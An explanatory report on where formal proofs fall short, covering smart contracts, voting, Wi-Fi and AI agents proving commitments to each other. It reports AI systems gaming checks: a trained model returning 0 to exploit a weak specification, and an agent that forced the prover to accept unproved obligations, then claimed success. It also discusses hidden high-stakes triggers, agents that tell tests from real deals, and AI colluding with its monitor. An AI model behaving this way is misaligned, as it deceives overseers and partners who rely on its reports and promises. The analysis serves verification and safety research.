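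The auditors who judged Claude's specifications were themselves language models, and Ma and colleagues call their verdicts "evidence rather than proof". How good such evidence is depends on how often the auditors miss a fault. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were demonstrably wrong, or 25.7%. If three such judges erred independently, a majority would still approve a wrong specification with probability

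3 × 0.257² × 0.743 + 0.257³ ≈ 0.16

Copies of one model probably make similar mistakes, which would bring the figure back towards 25.7%. The auditors in *SWE-Proof* could also run the prover on trial programs, so they may have done better than a judge that only reads. Still, some of the 56% that passed may be wrong, and the auditors may have rejected some good specifications.

### Error, exploitation and deception

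The FrodoKEM and SSH faults look like errors, since the agent misread or forgot part of a standard. Exploiting a weak specification is different, because the program meets the written requirement without doing the intended task.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model by rewarding it whenever Dafny accepted its program, with partial credit for programs that only compiled. The average reward on separate test tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. One task came with a formal specification that required only that the result not be negative. The model returned 0 and earned full reward for using a gap it had not created.

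Tan found the problem by reading outputs for five tasks, which doesn't show how much of the 58.1% came from exploitation. After filtering out weak specifications and tasks that gave away the answer, Tan repeated the training, and the reward peaked at 24.7%. The new tasks were also harder, which explains part of the difference.

The incentive is stronger if the model also writes the specification. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for a postcondition that is always true, because an empty specification that passes could otherwise score higher than a meaningful one that fails. *Vero* (2026), a test of agents that write code and proofs, fixes the specifications in advance and rejects proofs that add their own axioms. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that existing systems don't check whether a model has changed the original code to fit its specification.

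Philipp's agent came closer to deception. When it could not prove some obligations for ML-KEM, it inserted a command that makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, then reported success. The human reviewer noticed, and Philipp changed the agent's instructions to ban this use of the command. The agent later excluded code from proof in many places instead. Some exclusions are necessary, such as those for network access, so Philipp relied on human review rather than an automatic ban.

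The report of success was misleading, but that doesn't establish that the agent aimed to make someone believe the code was proved when it wasn't. The agent may have treated a passing prover as the goal, and it left the command in source code that the reviewer could read. Philipp calls the behaviour "specification gaming" and doesn't claim that the agent meant to deceive. The other experiments recorded what models wrote but not why, so they are evidence of error and exploitation but can't show whether any model meant to mislead.

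## Where the omissions lay, and which checks find them

The seven cases differ in where the omission lay and who could use it.

| Case | Promise | What someone proved or reviewed | Where the omission lay | Who could use it | Deliberate? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexter | Outsiders can't take providers' funds | Each entry point emits the specified operations | Permitted input | Anyone | No sign of it | None reported after a rescue |
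| Balancer | Pool tokens stay backed by the pool's assets | Two solvency properties | Sequence of calls | Anyone | No sign of it | Over $100 million, partly recovered |
| MakerDAO | Every DAI has a matching debt | Each function separately | Privileged functions, in a certain order | Governance and contracts it trusts | No sign of it | None known |
| Swiss Post | No server can change votes unnoticed | The protocol, if nobody holds the trapdoor | Setup | One dishonest mixing server | No evidence either way | None known |
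| Tornado Cash | The proposal penalises cheating relayers | Voters could review the submitted code, without a proof | Later code | The proposal's author | Yes | About $0.9 million by one estimate |
| libcrux | The library is formally verified | Selected modules | Mostly the verification boundary | Depends on the fault | No sign of it | Failed decryption in Signal |
| FrodoKEM code by an AI agent | The code follows the standard | No run-time errors | Misread standard | Nobody, because tests caught it | Looks like an error | None |

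The table is a poor guide to how common each type of omission is, because it includes only omissions that someone found and published. It would not include an escape hatch that someone hid well and never used. The table's one deliberate omission in seven is therefore weak evidence that deliberate omissions are rare.

The harm depended largely on who got there first. Rescuers reached Dexter's funds before any thief did, while Balancer was less lucky.

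The choice of check depends more on which part of the Hoare triple was at fault. A guarantee was missing for Dexter, Balancer, MakerDAO and the FrodoKEM code. The Swiss Post proof rested on a false assumption, and a proof about the Tornado Cash proposal would have too, so adding guarantees would not have helped in either case. Most of the libcrux faults were in code that had no proof.

### KRACK, a test from outside the seven cases

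In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens broke a 14-year-old part of Wi-Fi security that was, in their words, "even proven secure" (*Key Reinstallation Attacks*). Their attack, KRACK, is a good test of the classification because it involves neither blockchains nor voting.

WPA2, the security standard for Wi-Fi networks, uses four messages to agree on a fresh session key:

1. The first two messages carry random numbers from which the device and the access point calculate the key.
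2. The access point sends message 3, and the device installs the key.
3. The device confirms with message 4.

If message 4 gets lost, the access point sends message 3 again. An attacker who blocks message 4 can therefore make the device install the same key twice. The second installation resets the nonce, so the device encrypts new data with nonces it has already used. Repeated nonces can expose messages, as with the counter fault in hpke-rs.

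*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) cites a formal analysis of this handshake by He, Sundararajan and colleagues from 2005. Such proofs established that the session key stays private and that the two sides are who they claim to be. Vanhoef and Piessens note that KRACK violates neither property. The proofs lacked a rule about when a device may install a key, such as "a device installs a session key only if it has not installed that key before".

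KRACK belongs in the table as a sequence of calls that anyone in radio range might trigger, and it looks like an accident. In a worse variant, Android 6 and some Linux devices encrypted with a key of zeros. The Wi-Fi standard had sensibly suggested clearing parts of the key from memory after installing it, and on these devices the second installation used the cleared memory. About 31% of Android devices had this weakness at the time.

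KRACK suggests that the table also needs a column for what a model can express. If a model has no step for installing the key, nobody can write a rule about that step. Dexter's verifiers had the same problem with tokens arriving from another contract.

The first repair was also incomplete. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed the official countermeasure by combining two kinds of Wi-Fi message. According to Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), there was no formal argument at that point that the patches stopped the attacks. Their paper, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, supplied one using a more detailed model that included key installation, nonces and counters. The model reproduces the KRACK attacks when the countermeasures are left out, and they proved that certain countermeasures prevent the attacks.

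### "Only if" rules over every entry point

An "only if" rule, such as specification B for Alice's vault, starts from the asset a party promised to protect. The verifier writes down when that asset may change hands, and the prover checks the rule against every entry point, as it did for MakerDAO. Any filter that excludes an entry point from the check needs a written reason.

The check misses whatever the model leaves out. Checking the rule "tez leave the pool only if tokens arrive" at Dexter would have required a model of the token contract, and the model for Balancer would have needed to include the real rounding. The check also can't detect false assumptions about setup or about code installed later.

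A program can also satisfy a safety rule while refusing too much. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, proved that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. The network's software protects this property by cancelling some transactions that would leave an account's balance too low. An internal review later found that the software cancelled some transactions unnecessarily, which the proved property allows. Ruling that out requires a second property, that the software cancels a transaction only if a future transaction could otherwise fail to pay its fee.

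### Planting an exit in the vault

In a mutation test, the verifier puts a deliberate fault into code that passes its proof. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't exclude that fault.

Suppose Alice has repaired her 100-coin vault by adding `require day >= 30` to `migrate`, so that specifications A and B both pass. Bob then plants an exit:

```
leak():                      // anyone may call
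    amount = balance
    balance = 0
    pay amount coins to caller
```

The table shows the result for this and three other faults. A pass is bad news, because coins can now leave before day 30.

| Planted fault | Specification A | Specification B | B with a filter that skips `migrate` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No day check in `withdraw` | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| `leak` added | Passes | Fails | Fails |
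| No day check in `migrate` | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| `leak` added without the line `balance = 0` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Planting `leak` exposes the gap in A but not the filter. To find the filter, Bob has to plant a fault in each existing function as well.

The last row shows a gap in B. B refers to the number the contract stores as `balance`, so an exit that pays out the coins without changing that number doesn't violate B. B should refer instead to the coins the contract actually holds.

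*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes such a test on IronFleet, verified software that keeps several servers in agreement. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet contained code to make each request take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed.

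IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this limit, that their definition of correctness didn't include the property, and that an application could remove duplicates itself. They then added a comment to the code saying this. The running program was correct, but a later change could have removed the protection without any warning from the prover.

Fonseca and colleagues also automated the search with a tool that disables random pieces of code. The tool took an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts, depending on the function it targeted, to find a change equivalent to theirs.

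Mutation testing would probably have given false assurance about Dexter's specification. The method measures how tightly a specification constrains the code, but a tight specification can still describe the wrong behaviour. Dexter's specification followed the code so closely that almost any deliberately introduced fault would have made the proof fail. The code had no check that the seller owned the tokens, so a tester who deleted existing checks would not have discovered that this one was missing.

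### Testing the specification directly

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the specification instead of the code. The tool makes one small change at a time, such as replacing "at most" with "less than", and discards changes that only weaken the requirement. If the original proof still passes with a stricter version, the program does more than the specification requires. A person then has to decide whether the difference matters.

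*IronSpec* combines this with two other methods. The first automatically searches for results that no guarantee mentions, or for guarantees that ignore the input. The second uses small handwritten proofs that the specification accepts a particular good result or rejects a particular bad one. For example, a sorting specification should reject [42, 500] as the sorted form of [42, 1, 500].

Together the three methods found ten specification faults in six real verified projects. The simple automatic search gave the first hint of five of them, the small proofs of three, and the changed specifications of two. The specification of an Amazon encryption library allowed an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message, though the actual code appeared to be correct.

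Three of the ten were in a protocol for keeping blockchain servers in agreement, where the specification also describes what an attacker can do. One fault left the attacker without an ability it should have had, and another let it use honest servers' signatures without having received them. The two faults hid each other until Goldweber and colleagues added the missing ability, and the safety proof failed because of the second fault.

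The method has drawbacks. Of 61 stricter specifications that still passed, 13 pointed to differences that the developers had intended. The larger systems each took 80 to 191 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers, and people needed a few hours to several days to write the small proofs. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may find nothing if the code and the specification share a fault. It would not have helped Bob with specification A, because every variant of A is still about `withdraw`.

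More recent work tests specifications by running them. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a 2026 post from Proofs and Intuitions, applies random testing to specifications in Lean. It reports missing requirements in around 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks. *Verus-SpecGym* and *SWE-Proof*, also from 2026, use examples and planted faults to judge AI-written specifications.

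These results show that tests that take little effort can find many weak specifications, even ones that experts published. The tests work best when someone can supply sample inputs with right and wrong answers, which is easy for a sorting program but harder for a contract whose administrator may do something nobody anticipated.

### Proofs that pass whatever the code does

The simplest test for a vacuous proof is to replace the guarantee with `false`. No run can satisfy that, so the proof should fail. If it passes, the prover is treating the guarantee as unreachable.

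CertiK found such a proof while checking a contract for the Aptos blockchain written in Move, a smart contract language. The contract's setup function created a new coin, and the specification required that the owner could issue more of it afterwards. The proof passed. As a precaution, CertiK changed the code to destroy the right to issue coins, but the proof still passed, and it also passed with `false` as the guarantee.

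The cause was one line in the specification of an Aptos library. Because of a limitation of the prover at the time, that line gave every coin the home address 0x0. The contract required 0x1234, so in the prover's model the setup function always failed, and the prover had no successful run to check.

The prover exposes this fault when two of its options are switched on together. The first searches for contradictory assumptions, and the second treats a function that always fails as a contradiction. With only the first switched on, the prover gave no warning. CertiK now uses both routinely, but cautions that they miss some contradictions.

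Amazon's engineers had a similar problem in a C library that supports many of the company's security products. Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, spent a year moving the library's 169 proofs to other tools and found several mistakes in the specifications. In one, simplified here, a check ran only if a number a was both below b − 5 and at least b + 5. Whoever wrote it had used "and" instead of "or", so the condition could never be true and the check never ran. The mistake had been there for at least two years. A report from Amazon's own tool listed the line as never executed, but apparently nobody acted on it.

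Priya and colleagues found another mistake when they stopped assuming that requests for memory always succeed. In response, Amazon reviewed all its proofs made with the same tool and fixed many similar faults.

Vacuity checks miss guarantees that are reachable but trivial. In Chapar, one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, a test program checked that a post was not empty immediately after an `if` had already established this, so the check ran every time but could never fail. The program should have checked the post's photo instead.

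Deliberately asserting `false` in the code also tests the tools around the prover. IronFleet's build program looked for a summary line with the number of errors and then stopped reading. If the prover crashed, the summary still listed no errors, so the build program accepted any code, even code that asserted `false`.

### A list of assumptions, with evidence for each

Each entry in such a list should name the assumption, the person or program that makes it true, and the evidence for it. For sVote, one entry would have been the assumption that nobody knows an exponent that links the commitment parameters, with no evidence to list.

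Fonseca and colleagues' study is the best evidence that such a list is worth making. It examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 faults. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk, two were in specifications and three were in verification tools. Verdi, for example, treated one network read as a client's whole request, though a read may return only part of it. Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

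Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests these assumptions by duplicating messages, interrupting disk writes and simulating system errors. It detects 13 of the 16 faults.

A list can't include an assumption that nobody noticed making. One fault that the toolkit missed was in code generated from a function whose proof did not cover memory use. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the leading server.

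*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the assumptions behind a verified C compiler. In one example, a developer may assume that outside code supplies a non-negative integer n < 10. If the developer types n < 0 by mistake, no such number exists and every theorem becomes provable. Proving that at least one number, such as 0, satisfies the assumption rules out that mistake. But the outside code can still supply 11, so only examining that code can show that the assumption is true.

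### Comparing the proved code with the running code

In the last check, the verifier identifies the exact version that the proof covers, rebuilds it, and compares the result with the program in use. They then search the build settings for parts that the prover skipped or replaced, and repeat the comparison after every change.

Searching for replaced parts matters because many provers need substitutes for difficult code. One of Amazon's proofs covered a multiplication function that reports overflow, meaning a result too large to store. The specification mistakenly tested whether adding the inputs would overflow. The proof passed because, to save time, it covered only 0 and the largest possible number for one of the inputs, and the mistake makes no difference for those values. It does make a difference for 2³² × 2³², which overflows 64 bits, while 2³² + 2³² does not.

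Amazon's correction used the prover's overflow test, but during verification the build also replaced the library's multiplication with that test. Priya and colleagues point out that the corrected proof compares the prover's test with itself and checks none of the code that customers run.

Priya and colleagues also describe a function meant to confirm that a block of memory contains only zeros. Amazon gave its prover a replacement for this function. The real one breaks a rule of C and can give the wrong answer, although the researchers don't know whether it ever does in practice.

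Proofs about a design need this check most. Category Labs finished its proof about Monad's fees before engineers wrote the code. The code diverged from the proved model because the engineers didn't know that a colleague's new feature had changed how the program reads account balances. One computer on the test network crashed when a transaction could not pay its fee. The developers fixed the fault long before launch, and later proved that the C++ function matches the model. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* makes the same point about Raft, a protocol for keeping servers in agreement. Antithesis sells testing, but Monad's developers, who have no such interest, reached the same conclusion.

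A perfect match still says nothing about whether the specification was any good. Dexter's proof was about the code that ran.

### Which check for which omission

The table applies the five checks to the seven cases. Only the MakerDAO entry describes something that happened, and the others are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Case | What would probably have exposed the omission | What would probably have missed it |
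|---|---|---|
| Dexter | An "only if" rule in a model that includes the token contract | Mutation tests |
| Balancer | A planted swap that charges too little | An "only if" rule proved with exact fractions |
| MakerDAO | An "only if" rule over every function | Proofs of one function at a time |
| Swiss Post | A list of assumptions with evidence | Comparing the code with its specification |
| Tornado Cash | Comparing the code again just before execution | An "only if" rule about the reviewed code |
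| libcrux | Planted faults in every module, on every type of processor | More properties of the modules already proved |
| FrodoKEM code | A planted routine that returns only zeros | Detection of vacuous proofs |

No single check covers all seven. For Balancer and FrodoKEM, the planted fault would only have shown that the specification was weak. Someone would still have had to write the missing rule, such as a round-trip property.

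Using several checks also gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain unfound. Category Labs cites a method biologists use to count frogs. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂/m. Two searches that find 10 faults each, with only 2 in common, suggest a total of 50, of which 32 are still unknown. Real checks are rarely independent, though, and if they tend to miss the same faults, the estimate is too low.

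### What proofs found that reviews missed

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistake in the proved protocols. They attribute this to redundancy, because a fault in the code gets past the proof only if the specification or the prover has a matching fault. In four comparable systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol faults within a year.

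Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the counts directly, because the unproved systems were much larger and had many more users. Jones (2017) objected on a mailing list that the right comparison is with software checked by other methods at the same cost. The study can't be used to make that comparison, but it does support the narrower claim that the proofs worked for what they covered.

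More recent examples come from Monad. Its network agrees on the order of transactions before it executes them, using account balances that are three blocks old. To ensure that everyone can still pay fees, it reserves 10 MON, its currency, in each account. The first design enforced this reserve only for the sender of a transaction. But Alice can authorise a contract to spend from her account, so a transaction sent by Bob could empty it. Alice would then be unable to pay for her next transaction, which the network had already accepted, and the chain would stop.

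Engineers found this fault within a few weeks of starting the proof, before anyone had written the code. Category Labs admits that careful review or testing might also have found it. But when Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same design document in June 2026, it missed this fault, though it found a different and perhaps subtler one.

A proof about C++ code exposed a fault that is harder to see. The program read past the end of one 32-byte block to reach the next. The C++ standard forbids this even though the blocks are adjacent in memory, and a compiler may assume it never happens. Category Labs showed the danger with a short program that stored 123 in one block and then overwrote it with 0 from the neighbouring block. The compiled program returned 123 even though the memory contained 0. Claude missed the fault in the real code even when the engineers asked it to look for violations of this kind.

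This is one company's account of its own work, and it mostly tests whether a model can find faults the engineers already knew about. That favours the proofs, just as Trail of Bits' choice of known bugs favoured its fuzzer. Claude also found a fault in a function nobody had proved.

A formal specification may help find faults even without a full proof, as it did with the fault that crashed the test computer. Claude missed that fault in repeated reviews of the code and the design. When the engineers gave it the function's formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a wrong one. It found the fault when they then asked it to search for a counterexample to the specification. Category Labs now asks for counterexamples first, because its AI agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement.

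## When an AI agent offers a proof that it has bound itself

Two AI agents that deal with each other may have no court, common owner or past record to rely on. One agent could earn the other's trust by showing its code and a proof that the code does what the agent promised. The other agent then has to ask what the theorem leaves out, as Bob should have asked Alice about `migrate`.

### Programs that read each other

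*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Two people can't inspect each other's intentions this way. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) adds that companies can do something similar by reading each other's bylaws.

In a program game, each player submits a program. Each program receives the text of the other and then chooses an action. Suppose the actions are to cooperate or to defect, and the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma:

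| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Without access to code, a player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and get 1 point each, although they would each get 3 by cooperating.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

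He also proves that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone, which is 1 here. These include lopsided payoffs, so a binding promise can still be a poor bargain. For example, if one program always cooperates and the other defects half the time, they average 1.5 and 3.5.

Exact copying is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two programs defect.

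### Cooperation through proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced comparing programs' texts with searching for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

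The behavior of two FairBots is less obvious, since each seems to wait for the other. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. By the first program's code, if B has a proof, then A is true. By the second's, if A has a proof, then B is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
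3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S.
4. The system can prove step 2, so it can prove "A and B". Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

A real program can't search forever. Critch and colleagues therefore studied DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two DUPOCs also cooperate if the limit is high enough. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95% guessed that they would defect.

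Their program CUPOD does the reverse and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with a high limit on proof length defect against each other, although the rule sounds friendlier. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof that it defects is too long.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered this question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates, which gives CUPOD a payoff of 0. An agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection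 can therefore lose to a defector when it fails to find that proof.

An unconditional promise to cooperate is also risky. PrudentBot, another program by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. An agent therefore has reason to promise "I cooperate whenever you do" instead of "I always cooperate".

Some researchers avoid proofs and let each program run the other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that this approach treats two programs the same way if they behave the same way. In simple versions, the programs can keep running each other forever. A run also shows what a program does in only one situation, so it can miss a hidden trigger that depends on another.

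### True theorems that promise too little

FairBot and DUPOC are well protected against a misleading proof because each specifies the theorem it relies on, the theorem is about the exact choice the other program will make, and the code it reads in the other program is the code that runs. An agent that accepts a proof written by someone else may have none of these protections.

Suppose Alice has an AI agent that tells Bob's agent, "I cooperate whenever you do." Simplified, its code is:

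```
agent Alice

  decide(other, stake):
      if stake > 1000: return defect
      if proof found that other cooperates: return cooperate
      return defect

  act(other, stake):           // this result is the agent's real action
      if override is on: return defect
      return decide(other, stake)

  update(new_code):            // Alice only
      replace decide with new_code
```

Alice's agent could offer any of these theorems, the last two after small repairs to the code:

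| What the theorem covers | How the agent can still defect |
|---|---|
| `decide`, for stakes up to 1,000 | It waits for a deal worth 1,001 |
| `decide`, for all stakes, after Alice deletes the limit | Alice turns on the override in `act` |
| `decide` and `act` as they are today, after Alice also deletes the override | Alice calls `update` before the deal |

Each theorem would be true, and a proof checker would be right to accept it. The gaps resemble earlier ones: proofs that cover only some inputs, verification that covers only one component, and code that somebody replaces after the review, as happened at Tornado Cash.

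Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about such gaps. They say a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can switch to any action without changing what the other player observes. They prove that if both players can do this, and neither chooses its program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the game without code. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect, so showing code doesn't help two agents cooperate if neither can tell an honest partner from one with a trigger.

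### What a hidden trigger costs the other side

If Bob's agent defects, Alice's agent defects too, and Bob's gets 1. If Bob's agent cooperates, it gets 3 unless a hidden trigger fires, in which case it gets 0. Let q be the probability that the trigger fires. Cooperating pays when

3(1 − q) > 1, which means q < 2/3

So Bob's agent can accept a substantial risk. But suppose 80% of agents hide a trigger that always fires. A theorem about `decide` doesn't help Bob's agent tell honest agents from dishonest ones, because both can prove it. Among agents that offer the proof, q stays at 0.8, and the average payoff from cooperating is only 0.6.

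Adding a check that exposes three quarters of the hidden triggers and never accuses an honest agent lowers q to 0.5. Of 100 agents, 80 hide a trigger, and the check exposes 60 of them. The remaining 20 pass along with the 20 honest agents, so q is 20/40. Cooperating with an agent that passed then yields 1.5, which is better than 1.

| What Bob's agent does | Agents it cooperates with | Average payoff over all 100 |
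|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with everyone | 100 | 0.6 |
| Defects against everyone | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cooperates with agents that pass the check | 40 | 1.2 |
| Cooperates only with agents that prove the full promise | 20 | 1.4 |

The check is therefore worth up to 0.2 per encounter, and a theorem that only honest agents can prove is worth up to 0.4. The check has to expose more than half of the triggers, because at exactly half, 40 dishonest and 20 honest agents pass and q is 2/3. If it exposes three quarters of the triggers, cooperation is still worthwhile as long as it wrongly rejects fewer than half of the honest agents.

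The check also reduces what agents gain by hiding a trigger. Without it, a dishonest agent that wins trust gets 4, while an honest one gets 3. When the check is used, the dishonest agent gets 4 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, averaging 1.75. Honesty is the better choice once the check exposes more than a third of triggers, as long as other agents cooperate with those that pass. If agents can choose whether to hide a trigger, the 80% should fall.

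Duclaux and colleagues found a similar threshold in simulations with eight programs and the same payoffs, each lowered by one. They varied how much a program learns about its opponent and how confident it must be to cooperate. When programs required 80% confidence and the available information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. With the payoffs above, Bob's agent needs only slightly more than one-third confidence, so it would miss many good deals if it required certainty.

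Cooperation between agents can also harm other people. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who each promise to match any competitor's price, which can keep prices at the monopoly level. Duclaux and colleagues worry about an AI system colluding with another that is supposed to monitor it. In that case, the people in charge may want the two systems to know less about each other.

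### The theorem to ask for

Bob's agent should ask for a theorem about departures from the promise:

For every partner, every stake, every state the agent can reach and every version of its code, if the partner cooperates and `act` returns defect, one of the listed exceptions applies.

This is an "only if" statement of the same kind as specification B. With an empty list, the proof about Alice's original code fails, and a prover could report a deal worth 1,001 as a counterexample. For the proof to succeed, Alice's agent must remove the escape hatches or list them:

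- The stake is above 1,000.
- The override is on.
- Alice has replaced `decide`.
- The search for a proof of the partner's cooperation found nothing.

Bob's agent can respond to each of these exceptions. It can keep deals below 1,000, ask to see the override setting, and require notice before an update. For the last exception, it can supply the proof of its own cooperation. Critch and colleagues note that if the right proof is the first one a program tries, the search ends in a fraction of a second.

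A theorem of this form can still be worthless. If the list includes "the agent judges it necessary", the theorem allows every departure. The theorem can also be true of an agent that never cooperates. DUPOC with a limit of 10 characters finds no proofs, so it defects against everyone, yet the theorem "it cooperates whenever it finds a proof" is true. Bob's agent should therefore ask for at least one realistic case in which the other agent does cooperate. As with any other proof, it also needs evidence for the assumptions and for the identity of the running code.

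### Who should write the specification

Bob's agent should write the main statement, because it knows what it stands to lose, and Alice's agent should write the exceptions, because it knows its own code. If Alice's agent forgets or conceals an exception, the proof fails, whereas under specification A leaving it out protected her.

Bob's agent can still define the promise too narrowly. If the specification covers only delivery, Alice's agent might deliver the agreed data and also sell it to a rival without violating the specification. If both agents run on the same language model, they may overlook the same gap. A standard specification from an independent body would get more scrutiny, though any gap in it would affect everyone who used it.

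Alice's agent may also have a good reason to hide some of its code, such as the part that contains the highest price it would pay. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* studies programs whose actions and disclosures of private information both depend on the other side's program. Such programs could reduce the conflict between secrecy and proof, but Bob's agent still needs the main theorem to cover the hidden parts.

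### Exceptions stated in advance

An honest list of exceptions can make a commitment better, as economists have worked out for central banks. A government that wants low inflation can appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than the government does. Average inflation falls, but the banker responds too little when output collapses. The government can therefore keep the power to dismiss the banker, on terms that would harm the government if it used that power. It won't accept that harm in ordinary times, so the commitment holds. In an extreme crisis it would, and because the banker knows this, the banker responds more strongly to avoid dismissal.

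The economist Susanne Lohmann likewise starts from the premise that a well-designed institution combines credibility with flexibility. In her account, the prospect that an audience will punish a breach holds an institution in place, but some breaches go unnoticed or nobody cares about them. A stated exception for an AI agent has the same weakness if nobody checks whether the exception applied.

The payoff example shows how much disclosure is worth. Suppose Bob's agent can see before each deal whether an exception applies. It then defects in those cases and gets 1 instead of 0, so its average is

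3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q

This is above 1 for every q below 1. At q = 0.8 it is 1.4, compared with 0.6 for cooperating with a hidden trigger. If Bob's agent knows how often the exception applies but not when, the limit is again 2/3. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) model a case close to this second one, which they call "quasi commitment", where a central bank breaks its plan with a constant probability.

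The people responsible for an AI agent should be able to stop it, and this is a particularly important exception to the agent's promises. A promise that left it out would be either false or dangerous. Alice's override could be legitimate if she disclosed it, let Bob see when she used it, and accepted some penalty for using it.

Stated exceptions can still backfire. Economists found that a government that may abandon a fixed exchange rate at a cost can end up in a bad equilibrium, in which people expect it to abandon the rate and their expectations force it to. Two agents could similarly both end up defecting if each reserves the right to defect when it expects the other to. Exceptions should therefore depend on events that both sides can check, not on either side's expectations.

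### When the agent is a learned model

FairBot is a few lines of readable code, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. A theorem that the model will always keep a promise would have to cover all of them. Duclaux and colleagues say the gap between their small programs and such models remains open. A DUPOC that can't analyse the model's code would defect.

A model could instead write a short program and let that program act for it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models that write programs for such games, and some of those programs parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. Bob's agent can then ask for a proof about the short program. This works if the program controls everything the promise is about, as a smart contract does when it holds the coins. If the model can also act by another route, such as a second account,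 it could still break the promise.

A related design leaves the model unverified but sends all its actions through a small verified gate. The gate can block a forbidden payment however the model arrived at it. It is less useful for promises of effort, such as "I'll look for the best price for you", because blocking actions can't make the model search thoroughly.

Bob's agent may not need certainty about the model. Critch and colleagues also studied programs that cooperate with some probability. If each of two such programs can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least 0.9, both cooperate with probability at least 0.8. In the payoff example, any probability above one third is enough.

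But tests are a weak basis for estimating that probability. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent tested on certain inputs can still behave differently on all others. Tests deter betrayal only if the agent can't tell a real deal from a test, and some AI models may be able to. An agent with a trigger that fires only at high stakes would also have a perfect record on small deals.

There may also be theoretical limits. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, show that under strict definitions, a system that never makes a false claim, and that people can assume never does, cannot always match or exceed human ability. This doesn't rule out proofs about narrow tasks, but it suggests that a checker that is never wrong about other agents will sometimes have to answer "I don't know". Bob's agent should treat that answer as a refusal.

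### The dispute over provable AI safety

Some researchers want to use proofs to protect people from AI systems in general. Tegmark and Omohundro (*Provably safe systems*, 2023) argue that such proofs are the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Their main reason is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Even if nobody understands how a system works, people can demand a proof that each action it recommends is safe.

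In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) say such a guarantee needs three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. Above a certain level of risk, they want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is safe. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA only when a proof shows that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

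*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who questioned whether provably safe AGI was feasible, partly because a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when our understanding of physics changes.

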